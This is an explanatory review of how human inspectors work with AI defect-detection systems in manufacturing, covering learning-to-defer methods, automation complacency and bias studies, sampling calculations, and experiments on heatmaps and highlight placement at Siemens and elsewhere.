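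*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents a method for dividing cases among several reviewers. The software estimates how likely each person is to make a mistake on each case, then assigns all the cases together so that nobody exceeds their capacity. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

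### Confident errors

So far, a person sees an item only if the model is unsure about it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, as when a faint mark could be a scratch or a harmless reflection. The other is novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a novel item as one in a region with little or no training data. The cost rule handles ambiguity well but can fail completely on novel items.

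A model trained on pictures of scratches and stains may miss hairline cracks in a new supplier's castings, because the cracks resemble neither. If the model gives each cracked casting a defect probability of *p* = 0.1%, the system accepts them all and the reviewer never sees one. The reviewer's queue looks normal, and retraining the model on the reviewer's verdicts does not help, because none of those verdicts concerns a crack.

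A separate anomaly detector can catch some of these items. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) explains that models trained on labelled defects recognize only the kinds they have seen. Anomaly detectors instead look for any departure from normal. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) combine the two to inspect the printing on Philips electric shavers. An anomaly detector trained on 50 pictures of defect-free shavers first checks for anything unusual. If it finds something, a second model names the defect, such as a smudge or a fingerprint, and passes uncertain cases to a person.

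The researchers have not yet tested the whole process, and the second model's best result on three defect types was 20 right out of 24 pictures. Its uncertainty measure also needs work. In a simpler test with two defect types, one version gave a value of zero for uncertainty caused by gaps in what it had learned, which the researchers attribute to their method and the small test. The anomaly detector can also miss defects, and neither the second model nor the person checks any shaver it passes.

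Random samples of accepted items do not depend on any model's doubts. Suppose a line accepts 20,000 parts a day, one in 1,000 has a new kind of defect, and an inspector who finds 80% of defects checks 100 accepted parts chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one defective part that day is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰ = 7.7%

The inspector would take 13 days on average to find the first defective part, and about 260 would have escaped by then. Checking 1,000 parts a day would shorten the wait to about two days. At 1 euro per review, that costs an extra 900 euros a day, while 20 escapes a day cost 4,000 euros. If the new defect affected one part in 100, the inspector would have a 55% chance of finding it on the first day with the smaller sample. Sampling therefore reveals common defects sooner than rare ones, and the inspector may catch fewer than 80% of the defective parts in the sample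 when almost every part is sound.

A plant can use the same samples to check the calibration of low scores, which it cannot do with reviewed items. It must inspect about 600 randomly chosen accepted parts and find no defects to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of accepted parts are defective. If the inspector finds only 80% of defects, the plant needs about 750 parts. Singh and colleagues recommend logging every automatic decision with its true outcome, once known, and updating the thresholds as new confirmed labels arrive. Customer returns could supply some of those labels, but usually long after the parts have shipped.

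### Two recent tests

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, trained a model to abstain. They gave a small neural network an extra output, a reserve, and trained it as if it were placing bets. The network divides its stake between the possible answers and the reserve. A bet on the right answer pays *k* times the stake, and money in the reserve comes back unchanged. If *q* is the share on the right answer and *q*₀ the share in reserve, training maximizes the average of

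log(*kq* + *q*₀)

The network should hold money back only when it is unsure and *k* is between 1 and the number of possible answers. If *k* is below 1, it should never bet, and if *k* is above the number of possible answers, it should always bet everything.

One study used a model to grade written reports about medical devices as a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. The 266,170 reports came from a US Food and Drug Administration database. A fifth of them were set aside for testing, and the model graded 94.68% of these correctly. When it abstained on about 10% of the test reports, it graded 97.23% of the rest correctly, a 48% reduction in the error rate. When it abstained on about 30%, almost all of its remaining answers were correct.

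The 48% drop in errors applies only to the reports that the model kept, and no human reviewers took part. If the model would otherwise have made 5.32% errors overall, it would have been wrong on about 28% of the reports it set aside. Reviewers would have to get less than about 28% of these harder reports wrong for total errors to fall. If they got 20% wrong, total errors would fall by about 16%. Near-duplicate reports of the same event may also have ended up in both the training and test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

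The reports describe devices already in use, so the result is weak evidence about finding defects in production-line images. The same paper also simulates solder faults, which is closer to factory work, but the simulation uses process measurements such as humidity and paste viscosity instead of images. Abstaining on just under 10% of cases cut the error rate by 63% in an easy version and by 19% in a harder one, where faulty and sound boards had more similar measurements. Abstention apparently helps less when the model has reason to doubt many more cases than it is allowed to refer to a person.

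Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, added an option between automatic decision and full review. Their data are wafer maps, which show where the faulty chips lie on a silicon wafer. Engineers can use patterns such as a ring at the edge or a line across the middle to identify which process step went wrong. If the model is at least 95% confident, it names the pattern without human review. If not, the software checks whether the model's two leading candidates have similar shapes, using a table calculated in advance from measurements of known patterns. If they do, an engineer chooses between the two. All other wafers get a full review.

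| Action | Share of wafers | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic diagnosis | 94.2% | 99.75% |
| Choice of two patterns | 1.9% | 95.2% of pairs included the labelled pattern |
| Full review | 3.8% | No engineers tested |

The shape table makes the choices more useful. A simpler rule offered two candidates whenever their probabilities totaled at least 95%, but three quarters of its pairs included "no pattern", which does little to help an engineer identify the fault.

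Chu and Chung assumed that a full review costs 1, a choice between two patterns costs 0.2 and a wrong automatic diagnosis costs 10. The average cost per wafer was 0.0656 with the two-pattern option and 0.0810 without it, a saving of 19%. Their calculation includes no cost for cases where neither pattern is right. If each of those cases also cost 10, the saving would fall to between 7% and 8%.

The automatic group still has an error rate of 0.25%, so about 80 of the 34,590 test wafers got a confident but wrong diagnosis that no engineer would check. Most wafers in that group have no pattern and are probably easy. If all the errors were on wafers with a pattern, the error rate among those would be about 2%. The method also assumes that every wafer fits one of the known classes, so it offers no protection against a new kind of pattern.

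### Learning to defer

The cost rule above uses one average error rate for the reviewer, but people are better at finding some defects than others. Suppose two parts both have *p* = 10%, one because of a possible scratch and the other because of a possible hairline crack. The reviewer misses 5% of scratches and 70% of cracks. With the same costs as before, a review costs 2.45 euros on average for the first part and 15.45 for the second, while rejecting either costs 9. The system should send the part with the possible scratch to the reviewer and reject the part with the possible crack without review. A rule based on the reviewer's average miss rate of 20% would send both parts to the reviewer.

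Learning to defer builds this difference into the system. Madras and colleagues (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to take account of the strengths and weaknesses of whoever decides after it. In their tests, whatever share of cases went to that decision-maker, the results were more accurate than with a model that considered only its own uncertainty. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is to defer when

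P(person is right | item) ≥ P(model is right | item)

The model keeps an item at 60% confidence if the person would be right only half the time, but an item at 95% confidence goes to the person if they would be right 99% of the time. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe the general form of this rule, in which the system chooses the decision-maker with the lowest total of expected error cost and consultation fee.

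Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from examples of a person's decisions. The model has one output for each possible label and another for "defer". Training on an item always raises the output for the true label, and raises "defer" only if the person judged that item correctly. The model learns which kinds of items the person handles well. This normally takes a human verdict on every training item, even the easy ones. When there are several reviewers, the method of Alves and colleagues needs a verdict from only one of them on each item.

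A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift, as attention fades or returns after a break. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly recognized 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the person's latest decisions were correct and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts in those tests were simulated.

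Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that assigns cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person or the model is better. This calibration is impossible if the person relies on information that the system does not have. For example, an inspector who tilts a part in the light or feels for a rough edge may catch defects that the picture does not show, and the system cannot identify those parts from the picture.

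Factories also rarely know when a reviewer is wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a setting where feedback on human decisions arrives late and only for some cases. At many inspection stations, the reviewer's verdict is itself the record of whether the part was defective. A system that learns from those records will treat the reviewer as always right and send them too many items. To measure the reviewer's errors, the plant needs parts whose condition it has established another way, such as by an electrical test or by cutting them open.

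## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

An inspector who checks a good AI's work has very little to find. If 0.5% of items are defective and the machine misses 5% of defects, only one item in 4,000 is a defect that the machine passed (0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025). At ten seconds per item, an inspector who looks at everything works for 11 hours on average before seeing one, and longer if the machine misses fewer defects.

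| Defects the machine misses | Items per machine miss | Hours of review per machine miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 11 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 556 |

Laboratory studies of sustained attention, like the search experiments described earlier, use far more frequent targets. Grier et al. (2003) put the typical rate at 2% to 5% of events, 80 to 200 times the rate in the first row.

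The inspector's own misses also make the machine look better than it is. Suppose the machine misses 5 defects in 100 and the inspector notices 3 of those 5. Nobody at the station knows about the other 2, so the machine seems to have missed 3 defects out of 98, and it would seem to have missed none if the inspector had stopped looking.

### From rarity to error

Researchers distinguish two mistakes that people make with an automated aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as passing a cracked casting that the AI left unmarked. A commission error is following a wrong output, such as scrapping a sound casting because the AI drew a red box around a reflection. In inspection, omission errors let defective parts through (escapes), and commission errors cause false rejects.

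An inspector who has seen thousands of sound parts expects the next one to be sound. Looking closely takes effort and almost never turns up a defect, while other jobs, such as loading parts or filling in records, show results at once, so the inspector tends to skip the check. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop in which correct advice builds trust and trust reduces checking. When the aid is reliable, checking less usually has no bad consequences, so the habit grows stronger.

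Psychologists call the result automation complacency when people check an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and automation bias when they follow the system's output, or the lack of an alert, over other available evidence.

### The flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

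After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. An inspection model with a steady miss rate resembles that condition, even if the rate is mediocre. But when participants only had to monitor the routine, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability.

That last result is encouraging for plants that give the inspector no other duties. It probably doesn't carry over in full, because researchers could measure detection in half-hour sessions only if the routine failed fairly often. A dedicated inspector whose machine misses one defect every 11 hours has a much duller task.

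### Checking without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked before accepting a machine's advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve sticking open, they had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked unaided. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and two of its three versions also recommended or carried out the next steps. To check a diagnosis, a student clicked on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

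A diagnostic aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave the wrong cause for a fault. Eighteen of the 42 students using the aid accepted its wrong answer, while only one of the 14 students working without it misdiagnosed the same fault.

Incomplete checking only partly explains why students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. While the aid was working correctly, they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. This share was lower when checking took more effort, falling from 97.6% for faults that needed two readings to 91.1% for faults that also required students to intervene in the system and watch what happened. But of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

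The second experiment tested whether such people had taken in what they looked at. In it, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid, and the simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or refused the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The researchers then asked them what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

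Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong advice had looked at all the evidence against it. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". So a factory log showing that an inspector opened each image for eight seconds is weak evidence that the inspector took in what was there.

The first experiment also supports keeping the person, although its headline result obscures this. The aid alone was right about 18 of 19 faults, or 94.7%, and the unaided students got about 91% right. Students with the aid were right almost every time it was right, and 24 of the 42 caught its one mistake. That works out at about 97.7% overall, better than either the aid or the unaided students, even though their checking was poor when it mattered most. It is also better than the average result in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where adding a person to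 a superior AI usually made things worse. One likely reason is that the students could consult readings that clearly contradicted the aid. An inspector who sees only the AI's picture, with a mark that could be a scratch or a reflection, has no comparable evidence.

### Experts, warnings and experience

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both sets of studies and attributed both problems to attention shifting away from the automated task. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Its strength depends on the person, the situation and the machine. On this account, an inspector who misses a crack the AI did not flag and one who scraps a sound part on the AI's advice may have made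 the same mistake of giving too little attention to the part itself.

The review found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training alone does not prevent them. For example, in a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to work out whether ice was forming on the wing or the tailplane, with or without an aid. When the aid was wrong, pilots who had it did worse than those who didn't, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that its advice did not fit. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended a response.

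Seeing the machine fail does seem to help. In the second life-support experiment, all 88 students received the same warning, but half of them also met a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Of those 44, 2 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings instead of 92.0%. They stayed this thorough for the whole session of about two hours, even as their trust in the aid recovered. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% in their group's previous studies, so the size of the problem varies with the set-up.

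Nobody can tell from a two-hour session whether one early failure would keep an inspector alert for a year. On a line where machine misses are one in 4,000, training would at least need to expose the inspector to some deliberately.

### How close are these tasks to inspection?

The original evidence comes from flight simulation and process control. Inspecting solder joints differs from those tasks in several ways, some of which would make an inspector more likely to stop checking the machine and others less likely.

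The students in the life-support study knew from an alarm that something was wrong and had to decide whether the aid's diagnosis was correct. An engineer does something similar when reviewing an AI's diagnosis of a wafer pattern or its proposal for a new machine setting. Searching for a possible flaw in a circuit board that has already passed inspection is closer to the flight simulation, where participants had to notice malfunctions that the automation had not reported.

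Failures were also far more common in the laboratory. The aid in the second life-support experiment gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Among students for whom the aid had not failed earlier, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. The longer run did not make students significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, but this is weak evidence about what would happen after 4,000 correct ones. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which develop over months or years at work had to develop within hours in their laboratory.

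More recent evidence comes largely from outside factories. Drivers who use partial automation, like inspectors, watch a system that nearly always works. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road when the system was on, and others did not. Some found that drivers had a less suitable mental workload with automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Operators on the appliance line described earlier also looked less, but nobody tested whether they then missed more defects.

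The failures of newer AI may be harder to anticipate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. People normally assume that a colleague who can spot a hairline crack will also notice a missing screw. An inspector who assumes the same of such a model may check less carefully for simple defects that the model could miss.

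### When is it rational not to look?

All this assumes that the inspector ought to check more. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed that. They argued that a person with several things to watch should check each one only as often as needed, and that a highly reliable machine needs few checks. Even an optimal schedule will miss some failures that occur between checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out the optimal rate of checking and show that people checked less often than that.

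On the line with one machine miss per 4,000 items, about one passed part in 3,900 is defective. At the previous section's costs of 200 euros per escape and 1 euro per check, each passed part carries an expected loss of about 5 cents. An inspector who finds 80% of defects would save about 4 cents by spending 1 euro to check it. The plant should therefore want its inspector to ignore passed parts, except for random samples to discover new kinds of defect. Checking every passed part saves money only if an escape costs more than about 4,900 euros, before counting false rejects. An escaped defect in a brake part could easily cost more than that.

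Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" was unfair. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" when poor system design may be at fault. British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" listed as a factor in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents they examined back to 2005, and Aerossurance raises the possibility that the phrase was a convenient label. A factory manager could also call an inspector complacent when the inspector had only four seconds for a check that takes ten.

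Researchers have responded to this objection by measuring the checking itself. Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis and counted how many the student opened. By that standard, the students were mostly diligent. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, which the researchers consider a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked too little. The objection therefore rules out much of what people used to call complacency, but it does not explain why the other 11 followed the wrong diagnosis after doing all the necessary checks.

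Another reply, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculates the best monitoring strategy directly. It assigns a penalty to each way a person can divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In data from earlier experiments, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it in ways that carried higher penalties. This supports the original charge of complacency, at least under the model's assumed penalties.

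Whether a check is worthwhile depends on whose effort and losses are counted. The inspector does the work of every check and may never hear about a missed defect, while the plant or its customer bears the loss. Checking very little can therefore be rational for the inspector and still be wrong for a plant that makes brake parts. Moray and Inagaki are right that calling this complacency explains nothing. If a plant needs the checks, it has to provide time for them and attach some consequence to finding or missing a defect.

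### When alarms are usually wrong

People can also learn to ignore a machine. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". Frequent false alarms are a common route to disuse, and rare defects make false alarms hard to avoid. If π is the defect prevalence, *m* the machine's detection rate and *f* its false reject rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

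π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

When 0.5% of parts are defective (π) and the machine catches 95% of defects (*m*), raising the false reject rate from 2% to 5% lowers the share of correct flags from the 19% calculated earlier to 9%. The machine must reject fewer than one in 200 sound parts for half its flags to be correct.

An operator at Pfab and Rothering's electronics plant who cleared every alarm without looking would do as well as their dummy model, which was nearly always right but caught no defects. Few operators go that far, but expectation affects them in the same way as it affects inspectors checking parts the machine has passed. Most of the parts both groups see are sound, so they come to judge them sound quickly. The same operator can therefore trust the machine too much when it raises no alarm and too little when it does, and miss defects in both cases.

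Operators who tire of false alarms limit what a plant gains from a stricter threshold. Suppose the machine catches 95% of defects and the operator wrongly releases 5% of those, so the line stops 90.25% of all defects. With a stricter threshold, the machine catches 98% but raises many more false alarms. If the operator tires of them and starts releasing 10% of the defects the machine catches, the line stops only 88.2%. The stricter threshold lets more defects through than the old one once the operator wrongly releases more than about 7.9% of those caught. A plant that looked only at the machine's detection rate would see an improvement.

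### More automation, better days and worse breakdowns

A plant could respond to all these errors by giving the machine more of the work. The main evidence on what happens then is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which compared degrees of automation across 18 experiments. For example, an aid that recommends an action ranks above one that only diagnoses the problem, and an aid that carries out the action ranks higher still. The researchers calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results, using a correlation from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical).

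| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation made routine work better and easier, but left people less able to take over when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without this loss. The trade-off seemed to worsen most when aids went from only analysing information to also choosing an action. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments measured this, and both came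 from Manzey's group, so the figure deserves caution.

For inspection, the boundary lies between software that marks a scratch and software that labels the part a reject. The meta-analysis's breakdown figure, which appears to favour stopping at the mark, concerns automation that fails completely and visibly, so that a person has to do the job by hand. The evidence is less clear for an inspection model that silently passes cracked castings. The awareness measure includes omission and commission errors, but the results conflict. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. In the first life-support experiment, leaving the final action to a person did not measurably prevent students from following a wrong diagnosis. Six of 14 followed it when the aid only named the cause, 7 of 14 when it also recommended actions, and 5 of 14 when it carried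 them out.

Jamieson and Skraaning extend the doubts described earlier to these 18 experiments because they think complex workplaces differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is strongest for workplaces such as control rooms, where many systems interact. A station where one person compares one part with one AI verdict is much closer to a laboratory task, so the lumberjack effect is more likely to hold there. A plant can expect the effect when the AI goes down and the inspector has to judge every part alone.

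## Which screen designs help inspectors catch AI errors?

A screen can show only the AI's verdict, add a score, mark the suspicious spot, or hide the AI's output until the inspector has judged the part. Marking the spot is the design best supported by evidence from a real factory, but a mark in the wrong place can make people miss defects they would otherwise have found.

### A score or a heatmap at Siemens

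In 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, which they report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). They recruited all 56 available workers from one shift, who already knew the products. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a missing, wrong or faulty component. After excluding six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, the researchers had 48 participants with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

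All the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound), next to a reference picture of a sound board. The instructions explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. The researchers randomly chose some workers to also see a heatmap that coloured the places where the board seemed to differ from a sound one.

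The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives defective and sound boards equal weight:

½ × (share of defective boards rejected + share of sound boards approved)

Someone who approves everything gets 50% on this measure, although they would be right about 86% of these boards.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
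| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per board | 5.01 | 4.88 | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and took no extra time. Of the workers who had it, 73.1% did better than the AI alone.

Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. The AI's rates imply that it missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and rejected 3 of the 172 sound ones, for 5 errors in 200. The score-only workers made about 13 errors each, of which fewer than one came from accepting a wrong verdict and the rest from overruling correct ones. On average, each released more than four defective boards that the AI had flagged. A low score indicated a probable fault but not its location, and workers apparently approved the board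 when they could not find the fault.

The heatmap largely solved that problem, but workers using it detected about 93% of defects, the same as the AI. Their small advantage in balanced accuracy came from rejecting fewer sound boards, about 0.4% compared with the AI's 1.7%. For every 200 boards, the factory would pay for 16 minutes of work and avoid rejecting about two sound boards.

If the factory had rejected every board that either a worker with a heatmap or the AI rejected, fewer than 1% of the defective boards would have escaped instead of 7%. False rejects would have been about 2%. Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all the AI's mistakes, so almost every defective board they missed was one that the AI had flagged. This calculation assumes that workers would judge the boards the same way under the new rule.

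### How far the Siemens result reaches

One board in seven was defective, which is plausible for boards a machine has already rejected but far more than on a typical line. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it probably had little effect on the comparison, because both groups saw the same pictures. That may be too optimistic, because inspectors who almost never find a defect could start checking only the coloured areas, and a heatmap would then help them less in catching what the AI missed.

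The session was also short, at about 17 minutes with five seconds per board, while complacency in the flight simulation described earlier took about 20 minutes to appear. The AI was wrong on one in every 40 boards, often enough to keep people checking. It gave only five wrong verdicts, so the difference between overruling 86.4% and 96.9% of them is about half an error per worker. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the score alone helped or harmed.

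The researchers had links to industry. In the preprint, Senoner and colleagues disclose that Torbjørn Netland received funding from Siemens, "without competing interest", and state that the funders had no control over the research. The published article lists EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers, as a present address. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and assigned workers at random, which limits how much these interests could have influenced the result.

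In the same paper, laypeople recruited online inspected the same boards, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. In another of the paper's experiments, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. However, they overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts with the heatmap, compared with 57.7% without it. The heatmap made them agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which improved their results because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

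### When the highlight marks the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Participants saw a picture of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. A message beforehand gave them a simulated AI's verdict. In half of these trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers deliberately put some of these boxes in the wrong place.

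Two thirds of the moulds had a fault. For 70% of the pictures, the AI's verdict was correct and any box was in the right place. The other 30% were split equally between misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes. In the misplaced-box cases, the AI correctly classified the mould as faulty, but the box surrounded a bar without a fault.

One experiment used six kinds of fault, including air bubbles, hairs and scratches. Adding boxes cut the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%. The other used only fractures, the hardest fault to spot, and boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. These averages hide opposite effects:

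| AI output | Six faults: verdict only | Six faults: with box | Fractures: verdict only | Fractures: with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault flagged, box correct | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault flagged, box misplaced | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Sound mould flagged | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Sound mould passed | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

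*Share of wrong decisions by participants. Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.*

When the box was misplaced, participants passed more than half of the moulds with fractures, even though the AI had correctly labelled these moulds faulty. They apparently checked the box, found sound chocolate and decided that the AI had made a mistake.

Eye tracking showed that when a box was misplaced, participants spent less time looking at the rest of the mould, 0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 in the six-fault experiment and 1.6 instead of 2.6 in the fractures experiment. They also looked at the actual fault less often, in 75.5% of pictures instead of 85.8%, and in 53.6% instead of 74.9%. In both experiments, this drop was about as large as the rise in errors, so most of the additional errors probably occurred because people never looked at the fault. Many of the life-support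 students described earlier, by contrast, had looked at the evidence without taking it in. A few participants hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched extensively, and most fell in between.

The participants were not trained inspectors, and faults were far more common than on most lines. The images were also unusually simple, with no harmless marks that resembled faults. That probably explains why false alarms did so little damage, since participants could look at the box and immediately see that the bar was sound. On a metal casting with harmless stains, an inspector who saw a box around a stain could scrap a good part.

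### Why both results can be right

A highlight directs an inspector's search, so its value depends on whether it marks the right place. The Siemens workers probably would not have done so well unless most heatmaps marked the right component. In the chocolate experiments, well-placed highlights also helped a lot, and the harm came from misplaced ones.

The chocolate results give a rough idea of how many misplaced highlights a plant could tolerate. Suppose the AI correctly flags a batch of defective parts but marks the wrong place on a share *w* of them. With fractures, a correct box lowered errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised them by 24.8. Boxes therefore reduce the number of missed defects as long as

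30.8 × (1 − *w*) > 24.8 × *w*

This holds when *w* is below about 55%. The same calculation gives 58% for the six-fault experiment. The real limits could be lower. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on marks that were usually right, and so made more wrong decisions when a mark was wrong.

Highlights that are accurate on average can still regularly fail on one type of defect. PatchCore scores a picture by its most unusual patch, and a heatmap can show how unusual every patch is. If a harmless reflection is more unusual than a hairline crack beside it, the software may reject the part because of the reflection and colour the reflection most strongly. An inspector who recognizes the reflection may then release the cracked part. A plant can check for this by comparing heatmaps with known defect locations, separately for each type of defect. With other image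 models, a separate method often produces the heatmap, and different methods can mark different areas for the same verdict.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights, supports this explanation. Highlights sometimes improved performance, but in many studies they had no effect or did harm. When people had to judge the image itself, as inspectors do, the benefits usually appeared only when the AI was right. The radiologists' results fit this pattern, but the Siemens workers also overruled more of the AI's wrong verdicts, perhaps because they could compare each coloured area with a picture of a sound board.

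The way a mark is drawn also matters. Müller and colleagues describe a 1993 study of radiological images in which complete circles around suspected tumours, compared with broken outlines, helped people find tumours inside the circle but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. In mammography, marks improved the performance of weaker readers but reduced that of stronger ones. A plant might therefore let experienced inspectors switch the marks off, although this would need testing.

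Highlights can also influence judgements about how serious a visible flaw is. In Müller and Knoll's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, participants decided whether to keep or discard visibly faulty chocolate bars. Heatmaps made them discard more bars with large but inconspicuous faults and fewer bars with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when they relied on the heatmap without looking at the original picture. Showing the plain picture first, or beside the heatmap, might therefore prevent some of this bias.

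### Judging before the AI's verdict appears

A screen can also hide the AI's verdict until the inspector has given one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order with 150 people recruited online in Spain (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or change it before giving their own. The other half gave their own rating first, then saw the AI's and confirmed or changed it.

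In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. But most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong rating. Only 32 of these 74 people (43.2%) then chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the equivalent step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the remaining 42, only 10 adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 settled on "medium".

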